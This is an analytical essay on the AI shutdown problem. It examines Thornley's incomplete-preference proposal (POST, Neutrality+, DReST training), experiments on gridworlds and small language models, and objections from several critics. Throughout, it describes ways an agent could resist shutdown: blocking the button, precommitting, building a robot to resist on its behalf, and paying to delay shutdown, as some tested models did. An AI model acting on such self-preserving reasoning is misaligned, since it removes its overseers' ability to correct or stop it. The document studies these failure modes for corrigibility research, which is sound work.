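Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without the press to what it expects to happen with it, and will reliably try to press the button if it has the opposite preference. It can therefore be trusted to leave the button alone only if it has neither preference.

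Completeness is not among the six assumptions. It matters when we ask whether a useful agent could lack all such preferences. A useful agent must prefer some trajectories to others of the same length. Suppose it prefers a long trajectory that earns $2 to a long one that earns $1, and compare both with some short trajectory. If its preferences are complete, it can lack a preference only by being indifferent, which leaves two cases:

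- If it is indifferent between the short trajectory and the long one that earns $1, it prefers the long one that earns $2 to the short one.
- If it is indifferent between the short trajectory and the long one that earns $2, it prefers the short one to the long one that earns $1.

So the agent can be indifferent between the short trajectory and at most one of the two. The same holds if we add long trajectories that earn $3, $4 and so on. Designers could tune the agent to be indifferent at exactly $2, but one more cent would give it a reason to delay shutdown, and one cent less would give it a reason to hasten shutdown.

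Thorstad objects to the assumption about tampering because a person's request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would end badly, and because an agent that cares about people's wishes is not indifferent between obeying and disobeying. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. The objection is a good reason not to treat the theorem as a prediction about every agent, but it helps less with an agent that learned the wrong goals, which is the case Thornley's proposal is meant to cover.

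### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley's solution is to give up completeness. The agent should satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

- It has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has a gap between every two trajectories of different lengths.

A trajectory in which nobody ever presses the button counts as a separate length. A POST agent can prefer earning $2 to earning $1 when the runs are the same length, but it has no preference between a long run and a short one, even if one earns a million dollars and the other nothing. No improvement closes these gaps, whereas the farmer's gap between sorghum and rice closes once the subsidy reaches 4. Thornley sees no reason why a gap should have a maximum size.

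Better forecasts can also close the farmer's gap, but a POST agent's gaps are between outcomes, so learning more about the world does not necessarily close them. Thornley suggests instilling these gaps in environments where the agent is certain of the results of its actions.

A POST agent's gaps are in its behavioral preference, unlike the gaps in the 2010 model. Thornley defines preference by behavior alone. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. A POST agent therefore picks at random between trajectories of different lengths. To rule out indifference, a trainer has to improve one option and check that the agent still chooses at random.

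### Timestep dominance

Outside a training environment, blocking a shutdown button usually makes shutdown less likely but not impossible. In Thornley's main example, an agent can leave the button alone or block it. Blocking uses resources that would have earned the agent 1 at the first timestep. If the agent is still running at the second timestep, it earns 2 more whether or not it blocked the button.

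| | Total if shutdown comes at step 2 | Total if shutdown comes at step 3 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Block | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its expected total blocks the button. But whenever shutdown comes, leaving the button alone earns 1 more. Thornley calls this relation timestep dominance. Lottery X timestep-dominates lottery Y if and only if:

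- X and Y give positive probability to shutdown at exactly the same timesteps;
- for each of those timesteps, X's expected total utility given shutdown then is at least as high as Y's;
- for at least one of them, it is higher.

The Timestep Dominance Principle requires the agent to prefer X to Y whenever X timestep-dominates Y, so it leaves the button alone here.

The same-timesteps condition matters when one option rules out a length. Suppose blocking always worked, so that shutdown could come at step 2 only if the agent left the button alone. Blocking would then have no expected total given shutdown at step 2, so neither option would dominate the other. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) extends POST to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between lotteries that give positive probability to the same lengths. Such an agent would lack a preference between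 leaving the button alone and blocking it perfectly, so it would sometimes block.

Thornley answers that a competent agent never gives any length a probability of zero. If it did, Bayes' rule could never raise that probability again, and the agent might accept bets against that length on any terms. That seems right for an ideal reasoner, but the agent's behavior still changes abruptly when success becomes certain. In this example, it never blocks if blocking works with probability 0.999999, but sometimes blocks if blocking is certain to work. A real system that rounded tiny probabilities down to zero could treat the first case like the second and sometimes block.

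### From gaps to neutrality

The 2025 paper derives a more general version of the principle, called Neutrality, from the gaps. Neutrality has the same form as timestep dominance, but it uses the agent's preferences within each length instead of expected totals. Roughly, the agent never accepts a result it likes less within a length just to shift probability from one length to another.

Besides the extended version of POST, the derivation's main premise is that an agent with no preference between several results prefers not to give something up to make some of them more likely. Thornley illustrates this with a customer who lets a wheel choose her ice cream because she has no preference among the flavours. She would not bribe the seller to bias the wheel. For the agent, the possible lengths are like the flavours and the 1 it loses by blocking is like the bribe, so it prefers to leave the button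 alone.

Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes, on which you should keep the money because you are better off with it whether or not you go to jail. The argument fails because not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley, discussing a similar case, replies that such reasoning fails only because you would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. The agent has no similar preference between running for a long time and running for a short time. The reply succeeds if the gaps are real, but it doesn't show that we should want an agent with them.

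Neutrality keeps an agent from resisting shutdown only if, for every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that the agent likes at least as much given each length, and more given some length. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because resistance takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could use for its goals. One exception is an agent that blocks shutdown by accident. For example, an agent that makes paperclips might build its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley suggests having several ways to shut the agent down.

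### Ignoring the probabilities of different lengths

Neutrality doesn't determine which option the agent should choose when each does better at some trajectory length. For example, the agent might have to choose between earning $1 now and investing to earn $3 at the next timestep, with a 1% chance of shutdown before the investment pays off.

| | Total if shutdown comes early | Total if shutdown comes late | Sum |
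|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Invest | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Thornley settles such cases with a stronger condition, Neutrality+. If lotteries X and Y give positive probability to the same finite set L of lengths, the agent reliably chooses X over Y whenever

Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l), with each sum taken over all l in L

Here X_l is what X yields given length l, and u_l is the agent's utility function for lotteries of that length. An ordinary expected utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of its length. Neutrality+ leaves those probabilities out, so the agent behaves as if it could not affect them, although it may know that it can. In this example, the agent invests.

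The derivation uses these premises:

- The agent satisfies Neutrality.
- Among lotteries of any single length, its preferences are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy independence, which gives the function u_l.
- A yardstick makes utilities comparable across lengths. A gain at one length equals a gain at another if the agent is indifferent between two even-chance lotteries over those lengths, one containing the first gain and the other the second.
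- Its preferences over all lotteries are transitive.
- Swapping one part of a lottery for another leaves the agent indifferent exactly when it is indifferent between the parts themselves, provided that they have the same probabilities of each length.

The investment example shows how the premises combine. Invest is (0, 3) and Exploit is (1, 1), with the total for early shutdown first and the total for late shutdown second. By Neutrality, the agent prefers Invest to (0, 2.5). By the yardstick, moving 1.2 from the late total to the early one makes no difference, so (0, 2.5) is as good as (1.2, 1.3). Since (1.2, 1.3) is better than Exploit at both lengths, the agent prefers it to Exploit by Neutrality. By transitivity, the agent prefers Invest to Exploit.

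The yardstick also deals with a problem the retiring farmer faced, that the sum of two utility functions depends on their arbitrary scales. Here, designers can choose the scales by training the agent to be indifferent between particular lotteries. They can make gains in short trajectories count for less if they want the agent to plan as though early shutdown were unlikely.

Neutrality+ ranks any two lotteries that give positive probability to the same finite set of lengths. Thornley expects the deployed agent to choose only between such lotteries, so its preferences would be complete over the options it actually faces. The gaps have their effect earlier, in training, by making the agent ignore how likely each length is. This leaves open whether completing the preference in some other way would undo that effect.

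### What neutrality costs

An agent that ignores the odds of shutdown can be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent cares only about its user's bank balance. It can earn $1 by legal work or $2 by stealing, and it will earn a further $100 if it is still running at the next timestep. Stealing raises the chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99%, so the expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing. The agent still steals, because it ignores those odds and stealing yields $1 more whether or not it is shut down early.

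Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law. That limits the damage from one theft, but only if someone notices the theft, and the harm from the agent's first reckless act must be repairable.

Thorstad makes the same point about usefulness. A neutral agent won't give up anything to run longer, even if running longer would let it do far more good, and when it can pick its run length with certainty, it picks at random. The good lost this way has no upper limit. This is a real drawback, but it is hard to see how an agent could make sacrifices to run longer only when its designers would approve, unless it already shared their goals.

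Neutral agents can also have reasons to resist shutdown. Suppose resisting and surviving would be evidence that the agent is powerful, so it expects to make 10 paperclips if it does both. If it allows shutdown, it expects 1 paperclip with early shutdown and 3 with late shutdown. If it resists, it expects 0 with early shutdown and 10 with late shutdown. Neutrality doesn't settle the choice, but Neutrality+ with equal scales favours resisting, because the total is 10 rather than 4. Thornley points out that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. An agent that expected 11 paperclips in that case would choose the feeble attempt, which would hardly change its chance of survival.

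Commitments made in advance are more troubling. Suppose an agent will soon see a coin toss. After heads it earns nothing more, and after tails it can earn $3, but only if it avoids an early shutdown. It can now build a robot that will resist shutdown for it after tails. The robot increases the share of late shutdowns in which the agent has earned the $3, so the agent's expected total given late shutdown rises from 2.5 to about 3.3. Its total given early shutdown is 2 either way. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot if doing so is free, although it would not pay to resist after seeing tails. Thornley expects such commitments to cost enough to deter most agents, but this seems less certain than the claim that resisting directly costs something.

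### Training an agent to choose at random

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes training POST agents with Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent goes through the same environment many times without remembering earlier rounds, and earns less reward for trajectory lengths it has chosen often.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, give the formula for agents that collect coins. In round i, a coin of value c earns the reward

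λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent chose its current length in earlier rounds, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the highest total value of coins it could collect at that length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of a long run with more coins. Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one in the first round. If it collects everything it can in the second round, it earns about 0.95 for choosing the short length again and 1.05 for choosing the long one.

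An agent with a memory could alternate between lengths, but an agent without one does best by choosing each length with equal probability and then collecting as much as possible. Thornley and colleagues proved that every policy that maximises this reward over more than one round does both.

The first experiment used a simple learning algorithm to train agents in a single gridworld, a small grid with coins, walls and a button that delays shutdown. The agents learned to choose fairly randomly between earlier and later shutdown, and to collect coins effectively in either case.

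Cullen and colleagues then used two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 gridworlds of up to 5 by 5 squares, and tested them on 200 new ones. In one gridworld, shutdown comes after two steps, or after three if the agent presses a button. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 without pressing the button, or one worth 4 if it presses it. An ideal agent presses the button half the time and always takes the most valuable coin it can reach in the resulting number of steps.

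They measured two things. Usefulness is the share of available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality, as a score, is the entropy of its choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses between two lengths with equal probability. A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* reports these results for the new gridworlds:

| | PPO | A2C |
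|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Neutrality | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Usefulness compared with ordinary training | 11% higher | 18% higher |

An agent that chose one length about 79% of the time would score 0.75 for neutrality, so these agents still leaned noticeably towards one length. Agents with ordinary training were more useful than the DReST agents in the gridworlds they had trained on but less useful in new ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing randomly kept the DReST agents from memorising their training environments.

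### Tests on language models

The later version also covers two language models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cullen and colleagues trained them on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt offered two short trajectories and two long ones, with one good and one bad of each length. On 500 prompts about new kinds of task, the trained models almost never chose a bad trajectory and split almost evenly between short and long ones. Before training, Qwen assigned the long trajectories a probability of 99.5%, and Llama assigned them 79%.

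The more important test used 500 prompts with choices the models had not seen in training, where they could pay to make a later shutdown more likely. As in the example of blocking the button, paying raised the expected score but lowered the score given each length, so a neutral agent would never pay.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
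| Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

Training on sure trajectories thus changed how the models chose between lotteries, as Thornley's argument predicts. The models did not just become more random, since Llama's probability of paying was already below one half and fell further. But 30% is still well above zero, and a model that paid with probability 0.3 on each of ten independent choices would pay at least once about 97% of the time.

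The last row of the table, which looks much better, would describe a system that always takes its most likely option. That system would stop choosing at random between lengths, so by Thornley's definition it would have preferences between trajectories of different lengths, which the training was supposed to remove.

In control prompts where paying improved the score at each length, Qwen tended to pay, as a neutral agent should. Llama still tended not to, so it may have learned to avoid influencing shutdown in general. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, the prompts gave the model an explicit option to influence a human overseer, and training cut the rate at which it did so from 91% to 47%.

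These are small models answering multiple-choice questions, which is very different from working on a computer for hours. Cullen and colleagues plan to test agents in more realistic environments, including ones where they use a computer, browse websites and work in a terminal. They also want to compare how well POST and other conditions carry over to new situations. The proposal depends on the result, because a safeguard against badly learned goals is of little use if it is as hard to instil as good goals. Thornley expects POST to be easier to instil, since it is a simple condition and trainers can easily see which length an agent chose.

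## Whether a complete choice rule restores reasons to resist shutdown

One objection to Thornley's proposal is that an agent must always do something, even if it only leaves the shutdown button alone, so its choices will fit some complete ranking of its options. An agent with a complete ranking will usually prefer either a longer or a shorter run, which gives it a reason to influence the button. On this view, the gaps that designers trained into the agent's preferences disappear once it has to choose.

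The objection's first step is doubtful, because someone who follows the status quo rule always acts and still has no complete and transitive ranking. But a defence of the proposal can't rest on the agent having no ranking, since Neutrality+ already ranks the options that Thornley expects an agent to face in use. Even if we grant the first step, the objection fails at a later one, because whether a complete ranking gives the agent a reason to block the button depends on how it treats the chances of a short run and a long one.

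### One button, three complete rules

Suppose that if the agent leaves the button alone, it has an even chance of a short run worth 2 or a long run worth 10. Blocking the button reduces the value of either run by 0.1 and cuts the chance of a short run to 1%.

| | Short run | Long run | Expected utility | Equal weights | Worst length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 2 (50%) | 10 (50%) | 6 | 6 | 2 |
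| Block | 1.9 (1%) | 9.9 (99%) | 9.82 | 5.9 | 1.9 |

An agent that maximises expected utility blocks the shutdown button. The other two rules are also complete, because they give every option a score. One averages the values of a short run and a long run with fixed equal weights, and the other takes the lower of the two values. An agent that follows either of these rules does not interfere with the button.

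Under all three rules, the agent would choose a long run worth 9.9 over a short run worth 2 if it could have either for certain. Only under expected utility does this ranking give the agent a reason to make the long run more likely. A complete ranking of runs does not determine how the agent ranks gambles over them, and blocking a shutdown button is nearly always a gamble.

The button is safe here under any rule that respects timestep dominance, because leaving it alone is 0.1 better given either length.

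A complete rule of this kind can hardly take account of the chances of each length. Suppose two options have the same value given each length but different chances of a long run. If either option gets a tiny bonus in both lengths, dominance ranks it above the other. This is Savage's test for indifference, and if the ranking has no sudden jumps, the original options must tie.

Rankings with sudden jumps are a loophole, because an agent could use equal weights and break exact ties in favour of whichever option makes a long run more likely. Its ranking would be complete and transitive and would respect dominance, but the agent would block the button whenever it could do so without giving anything up, for example when it had spare computing power. Designers would need to make it break such ties in favour of leaving the button alone.

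The worst-length rule can also permit blocking when not blocking is better. If blocking lowered the value of a long run from 10 to 9.9 but left a short run at 2, both options would score 2, and the rule would permit either. The maxmin farmer's tie between subsidised sorghum and the lease arose in the same way. With equal weights, not blocking would still win, by 6 to 5.95.

### The axiom that the safe rules give up

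Both safe rules violate independence, as adding a coin toss shows. If the coin lands heads, the agent faces the choice about the button. If it lands tails, the agent has an even chance of a short or a long run, each worth 10.

| Plan | Chance of a short run | Value given a short run | Value given a long run | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave after heads | 50% | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Block after heads | 25.5% | 9.84 | 9.93 | 9.89 |

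After the coin lands heads, the agent with equal weights prefers to leave the button alone, but before the toss it ranks the plan to block higher. The plans differ only in what happens after heads, so under independence the possibility of tails should not affect the ranking. It does here because blocking removes most of the short runs worth about 2, so nearly all the remaining short runs are worth 10. The ranking under the worst-length rule also reverses, since before the toss the plan to leave the button alone scores 6 and the plan to block scores 9.84.

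This explains why neutral agents may want to commit themselves in advance, like the agent that builds a robot to resist shutdown on its behalf. The agent here has a reason to build a device that will block the button after heads. Thornley expects the cost of such devices to deter most agents, but in this example even a cost of 5 after heads, instead of 0.1, would not deter the agent, because the plan to block would still score 8.2.

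Independence is also relevant to Thornley's first theorem. As Thorstad restates it, the theorem assumes only that a higher chance of the better result is at least as good as a lower one, which an agent that did not care about the chances could satisfy. To conclude that the agent reliably blocks the button, we need the strict version, which says that an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a higher chance of X. Independence implies this strict version. The rule with equal weights violates the strict version because it gives every gamble between a long run worth 10 and a short run worth 2 a score of 6, whatever the odds.

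Giving up independence has precedent. Thorstad notes that some philosophers reject it for reasons unrelated to shutdown, and the maxmin farmer keeps it only for mixtures with constant acts. But the farmer gives it up to hedge, while the agent gives it up because its designers want it to ignore its knowledge that blocking shutdown makes a long run more likely.

A complete ranking can also protect the shutdown button by giving up continuity instead. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) splits each act into a yes-or-no shutdown variable and the rest of the act. It requires that preferences over either part not depend on preferences over the other. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outweigh any amount of another.

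An agent could use such utilities to rank "do not interfere with the button" first and the value of its run second. It would then leave the button alone despite the 9.82, and it could satisfy independence in full. But its trainers would have to teach it what counts as interfering, and Thornley proposed gaps because this seemed hard to do reliably.

### Shutdown times in place of priors

The two safe rules resemble rules that the farmer could use. Treat the length of the run as the state of the world, so that leaving the button alone becomes the act (2, 10) and blocking it becomes (1.9, 9.9). Timestep dominance is then the unanimity rule with the largest possible prior set, the one that contains every probability distribution over lengths:

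Σ p(l) · u_l(X_l) ≥ Σ p(l) · u_l(Y_l), for every distribution p over the lengths l

If X is at least as good as Y given each length, its average is at least as high whatever the weights. Conversely, the set includes distributions that put all the weight on a single length, so unanimity requires X to be at least as good as Y given each length. Leaving the button alone is better by 0.1 under every distribution.

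The farmer's completions therefore apply here too. The worst-length rule is the maxmin rule over this set, which Caution would select, and equal weights are equivalent to acting on the single prior 0.5. Under the α-maxmin rule with α = 0.75, leaving scores 4 and blocking scores 3.9. Every completion that satisfies Consistency ranks leaving at least as high as blocking. Protecting the button therefore requires little more than Consistency, the least controversial link between the two preferences, and a sensible way of breaking ties.

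But the agent's case differs from the farmer's. The farmer's crop doesn't affect the weather, so when every prior favours subsidised sorghum, the correct one does too. The agent's choice changes the chance of a short run from 50% to 1%, so no single prior can be correct for both options. With the correct chances for each, blocking the button scores 9.82 and leaving it alone scores 6. So even when every prior favours leaving the button alone, that does not prove that doing so gives the agent more of what it wants. The argument works only if the agent really has no preference between a long run and a short one. Thornley gives the same answer to Thorstad's comparison with tax evasion.

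The values of runs of different lengths also lack a common scale. The farmer has one utility function for both kinds of weather, but the agent's 2 and 10 are comparable only because its designers chose the scales for short and long runs.

The choice of scales makes no difference to the choice about the button. If we multiply the values of short runs by 100, leaving becomes (200, 10) and blocking becomes (190, 9.9), and both safe rules still favour leaving. Scales matter when each option is better for some run length. The agent that could earn $1 now or invest to earn $3 later chose to invest, by 3 to 2. If gains in short runs counted three times as much, it would take the $1, by 4 to 3. Designers who get the scales wrong may get an agent that invests badly, but they won't give it a reason to pay for a longer run.

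### A cycle, and how the definition avoids it

So far, both options could lead to a short or a long run. A complete ranking must also cover options that rule one of them out. A natural way to extend dominance is to compare two options only on the lengths that both can reach, and to ignore any length that only one can reach. That doesn't work, as these four options show:

| Option | Value given a short run | Value given a long run |
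|---|---|---|
| A | cannot happen | 9 |
| B | 5 | 8 |
| C | 4 | cannot happen |
| D | 3 | 10 |

A beats B on long runs, by 9 to 8. B beats C on short runs, by 5 to 4, and C beats D on short runs, by 4 to 3. But D beats A on long runs, by 10 to 9. These four comparisons form a cycle, so no transitive ranking can include all of them.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* cites a result by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura that a preference has a complete and transitive extension if and only if it has no cycle that includes a strict preference. The preference over these four options has such a cycle, so it has no complete and transitive extension.

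Thornley's definition passes this test because timestep dominance holds only between options that can reach exactly the same lengths. Among the four options, only B and D can reach the same lengths as each other, and neither dominates because B is better in short runs and D is better in long ones. This condition is easy to overlook in Thornley's 2024 work, where it appears in a footnote, but it is the first condition of Neutrality in the 2025 paper.

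Under this condition, a transitive completion always exists. Any cycle would have to stay among options that can reach the same lengths. Each option in the cycle would be at least as good as the next given every length, and at least one would be strictly better given some length. The value at that length would then fall during the cycle and never rise, so the cycle could not return to its starting point.

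One such completion averages the values of the lengths an option can reach. It scores A at 9, B and D at 6.5, and C at 4. But it gives the agent a reason to block the button if blocking is certain to work. Leaving the button alone still scores 6, while a perfect block scores 9.9 because it leads only to a long run.

No other completion removes this problem entirely. A short run worth 2 can tie only with long runs of a single value, so a complete ranking must put all other long runs above or below it. Designers could rank every option that leaves both lengths possible above every option that rules one out. The agent would then never block the button perfectly, but if people were certain to shut it down, it would accept any loss to make the shutdown less than certain.

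Designers therefore do better to complete the ranking only among options that can reach the same lengths, as Neutrality+ does, and to leave gaps everywhere else. The remaining danger is that an agent could be certain that blocking shutdown will work, which Thornley expects never to happen.

### Whether gaps close on their own

Even if designers leave gaps in an agent's preferences on purpose, the agent may have reasons to close them. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that it does. In their example, two people share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. One likes anchovy most and the other likes it least, so as a pair they have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings.

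Suppose they have a mushroom pizza. Someone offers to swap it for anchovy, and they refuse because one of them objects. If they had accepted, they would then have refused to swap the anchovy for pepperoni, because the other would have objected. They are left with mushroom, although both would rather have pepperoni.

Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract that the two sign before any offers arrive:

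1. With some probability, the person who dislikes anchovy gives up the right to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy.
2. With some other probability, the person who likes anchovy gives up the right to veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.
3. They set the two probabilities so that their overall chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same.

The commitment only makes pepperoni more likely and mushroom less likely, which both of them want. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar commitment is available whenever one option is better than another and a third is unranked against both. A single agent with such gaps in its preferences would have the same reason to bind itself or to rewrite those preferences. They conclude that gaps cannot keep an agent safe unless someone finds a way around this argument. A POST agent has many such gaps, because every long run is unranked against both a good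 short run and a bad one.

For example, suppose the agent has an even chance of a short run, which is always worth 2. A coin toss will decide whether a long run would be worth 10 (heads) or 4 (tails), so long runs are worth 7 on average. The agent could arrange to keep running after heads and be shut down after tails. The chance of a short run would still be one half, but long runs would always be worth 10.

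If the agent loses nothing by making the arrangement, the arrangement dominates doing nothing, so Neutrality alone gives the agent reason to choose it. With equal weights, the agent would accept any loss below 1.5 to make it. This agent does not make shutdown less likely overall, but it takes the decision away from people however the coin lands. The effect Wentworth and Lorell describe is therefore a real danger with neutral agents that can commit themselves, even though these agents never rank a long run above a short one.

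In the comments on their post, Thornley objects that Wentworth and Lorell consider only a short-sighted agent that compares each offer with what it already has. Thornley suggests a rule called Caprice instead. An agent whose preference gaps come from several utility functions avoids a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good according to all of them and better according to at least one. It picks freely among the remaining sequences. With this rule, the pair would accept anchovy without a contract if they knew that pepperoni would follow.

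Wentworth answers that real agents rarely know which trades they will be able to make. Thornley extends the rule to cover this uncertainty. Let A be mushroom, B anchovy and A+ pepperoni, and suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent can later swap B for A+. If it would accept that swap with probability p, then taking B now amounts to a lottery that gives A+ with probability 0.5p and B otherwise, and the agent compares this lottery with A. It never knowingly takes a worse option, and missing an opportunity it did not know about gives it no reason to change its preferences.

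The remaining case is a short-sighted agent with a far-sighted designer, which could be a training process. Suppose that half the time, taking B opens the way to an improved A, and half the time, taking A opens the way to an improved B. An agent that takes A with probability p misses an improvement with probability

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

whatever p is, so the designer gains nothing by making it choose one of them every time. But if the first kind of opportunity comes up 60% of the time, an agent that always takes B misses an improvement only 40% of the time. Real training environments are unlikely to be perfectly balanced, so training may put some pressure on the gaps. Thornley concedes that it might be an obstacle. Rewarding the agent for varying the lengths it chooses pushes the other way, and which pressure is stronger is a question for experiments.

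### A rule for following plans without closing gaps

Sami Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a formal rule for agents with gaps, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent does the following:

1. It discards every available plan that is strictly worse than another, along with any plan that it considers exactly as good as a discarded one.
2. From the plans that remain, it picks any that was not already strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point.

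The second step applies when the agent has turned down an option. In the farmer's trading loop, it makes the agent keep the rice, because plain sorghum is worse than the subsidised sorghum that the agent turned down.

Petersen proves that an agent using this rule and planning by working backwards never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain. This holds even when the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

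Petersen also asks whether the rule completes the agent's preferences in practice, by gradually reducing the options the agent is free to pick. Petersen argues that the rule does not do this if the agent knows which choices lie ahead. For example, a mule that cannot rank hay and water may set off towards the hay. From then on we can predict where it will end up, but it was free to choose either at the start.

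If the agent does not foresee new options, some gaps in its preferences can close. But Petersen proves that, when options have outcomes that are certain, the agent remains free to pick among at least as many options as there are separate groups within which it can make comparisons. For a POST agent, each length is such a group, so the best short run and the best long run always remain unranked.

Wentworth replies that what the agent does matters for shutdown, not what it was free to do. The agent could start with a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then stop people from pressing it. This is a fair objection to the rule on its own. The mule's walk is harmless because nobody needs to turn the mule around, but a shutdown button is meant to let people change the agent's course. Petersen agrees that the rule is not enough to make an agent accept shutdown, and relies on Thornley's other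 conditions for that.

Another commenter points out that the rule can make the agent reliably choose one unranked option over another. Suppose the agent can take A, or take B and later swap it for A+, an improved A. The rule excludes A, because A+ is available and better, so the agent always starts with B. If A and B involve runs of different lengths, the agent now has a reason to switch lengths, at least as a step toward A+. Petersen replies that the agent is still free to end up with either B or A+, and so has no reason to make one more likely than the other.

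### Whether closing a gap would make the agent resist

Thornley's main reply does not require all the gaps to remain. The agent already prefers leaving the button alone to blocking it, because leaving it alone is better given each length. Closing a gap adds a ranking without removing any that already exist.

This is true of any completion, but the new rankings, combined with independence, can conflict with the agent's preference for leaving the button alone. Suppose the agent comes to prefer a sure long run worth 9.9 to a sure short run worth 2. If it also satisfied independence and the other axioms of expected utility, it would have to block the button whenever the gain from a longer run outweighed the loss from blocking. It could not keep the new ranking, the axioms and the preference for leaving the button alone, and it might give up that preference.

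Thornley thinks this is unlikely to happen in deployment. The agent would have to face a choice between the two sure runs to close the gap between them, so it would have to be certain that each option ruled out one of the lengths. When it later chose whether to block the button, it would have to treat both lengths as possible again, which Bayes' rule does not allow. The argument is much weaker for training, where designers deliberately present sure runs of different lengths. If a gap closes there, the agent can carry the new preference into choices between gambles.

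Thornley's 2025 paper, most recently revised in July 2026, gives another reason to expect the gaps to last. An agent can avoid money pumps without completing its preferences if it uses resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it lets the past affect what the agent prefers now. Thornley answers that designers only need to know whether they can train an agent to choose this way.

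But resolute choice makes it harder to keep neutral agents from resisting. Before the coin toss in the earlier example, the agent with equal weights ranked the plan to block the button after heads above the plan to leave it alone, by 9.89 to 8. Thornley relies on the cost of building a robot to deter such an agent, but a resolute agent needs no robot because it sticks to the plan it adopted. If it adopts the higher-ranked plan, it will block the button after heads, even though leaving it alone is better by then given either length.

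Petersen's rule avoids this because it never requires the agent to choose against its current preferences. After heads, the agent first discards the plan to block, regardless of which plan it ranked higher before the toss. It uses the past only to choose among plans that are still acceptable.

However, Petersen's proofs about uncertain outcomes do not cover this agent. They assume preferences represented by a set of functions that each weight outcomes by their probabilities in the usual way, and the rule with equal weights does not weight outcomes this way. If the agent considered one offer at a time, a dealer could sell it a blocking device before the toss and, after heads, charge it again to remove the device. Petersen acknowledges not having worked out how the rule behaves in an agent that meets all of Thornley's conditions.
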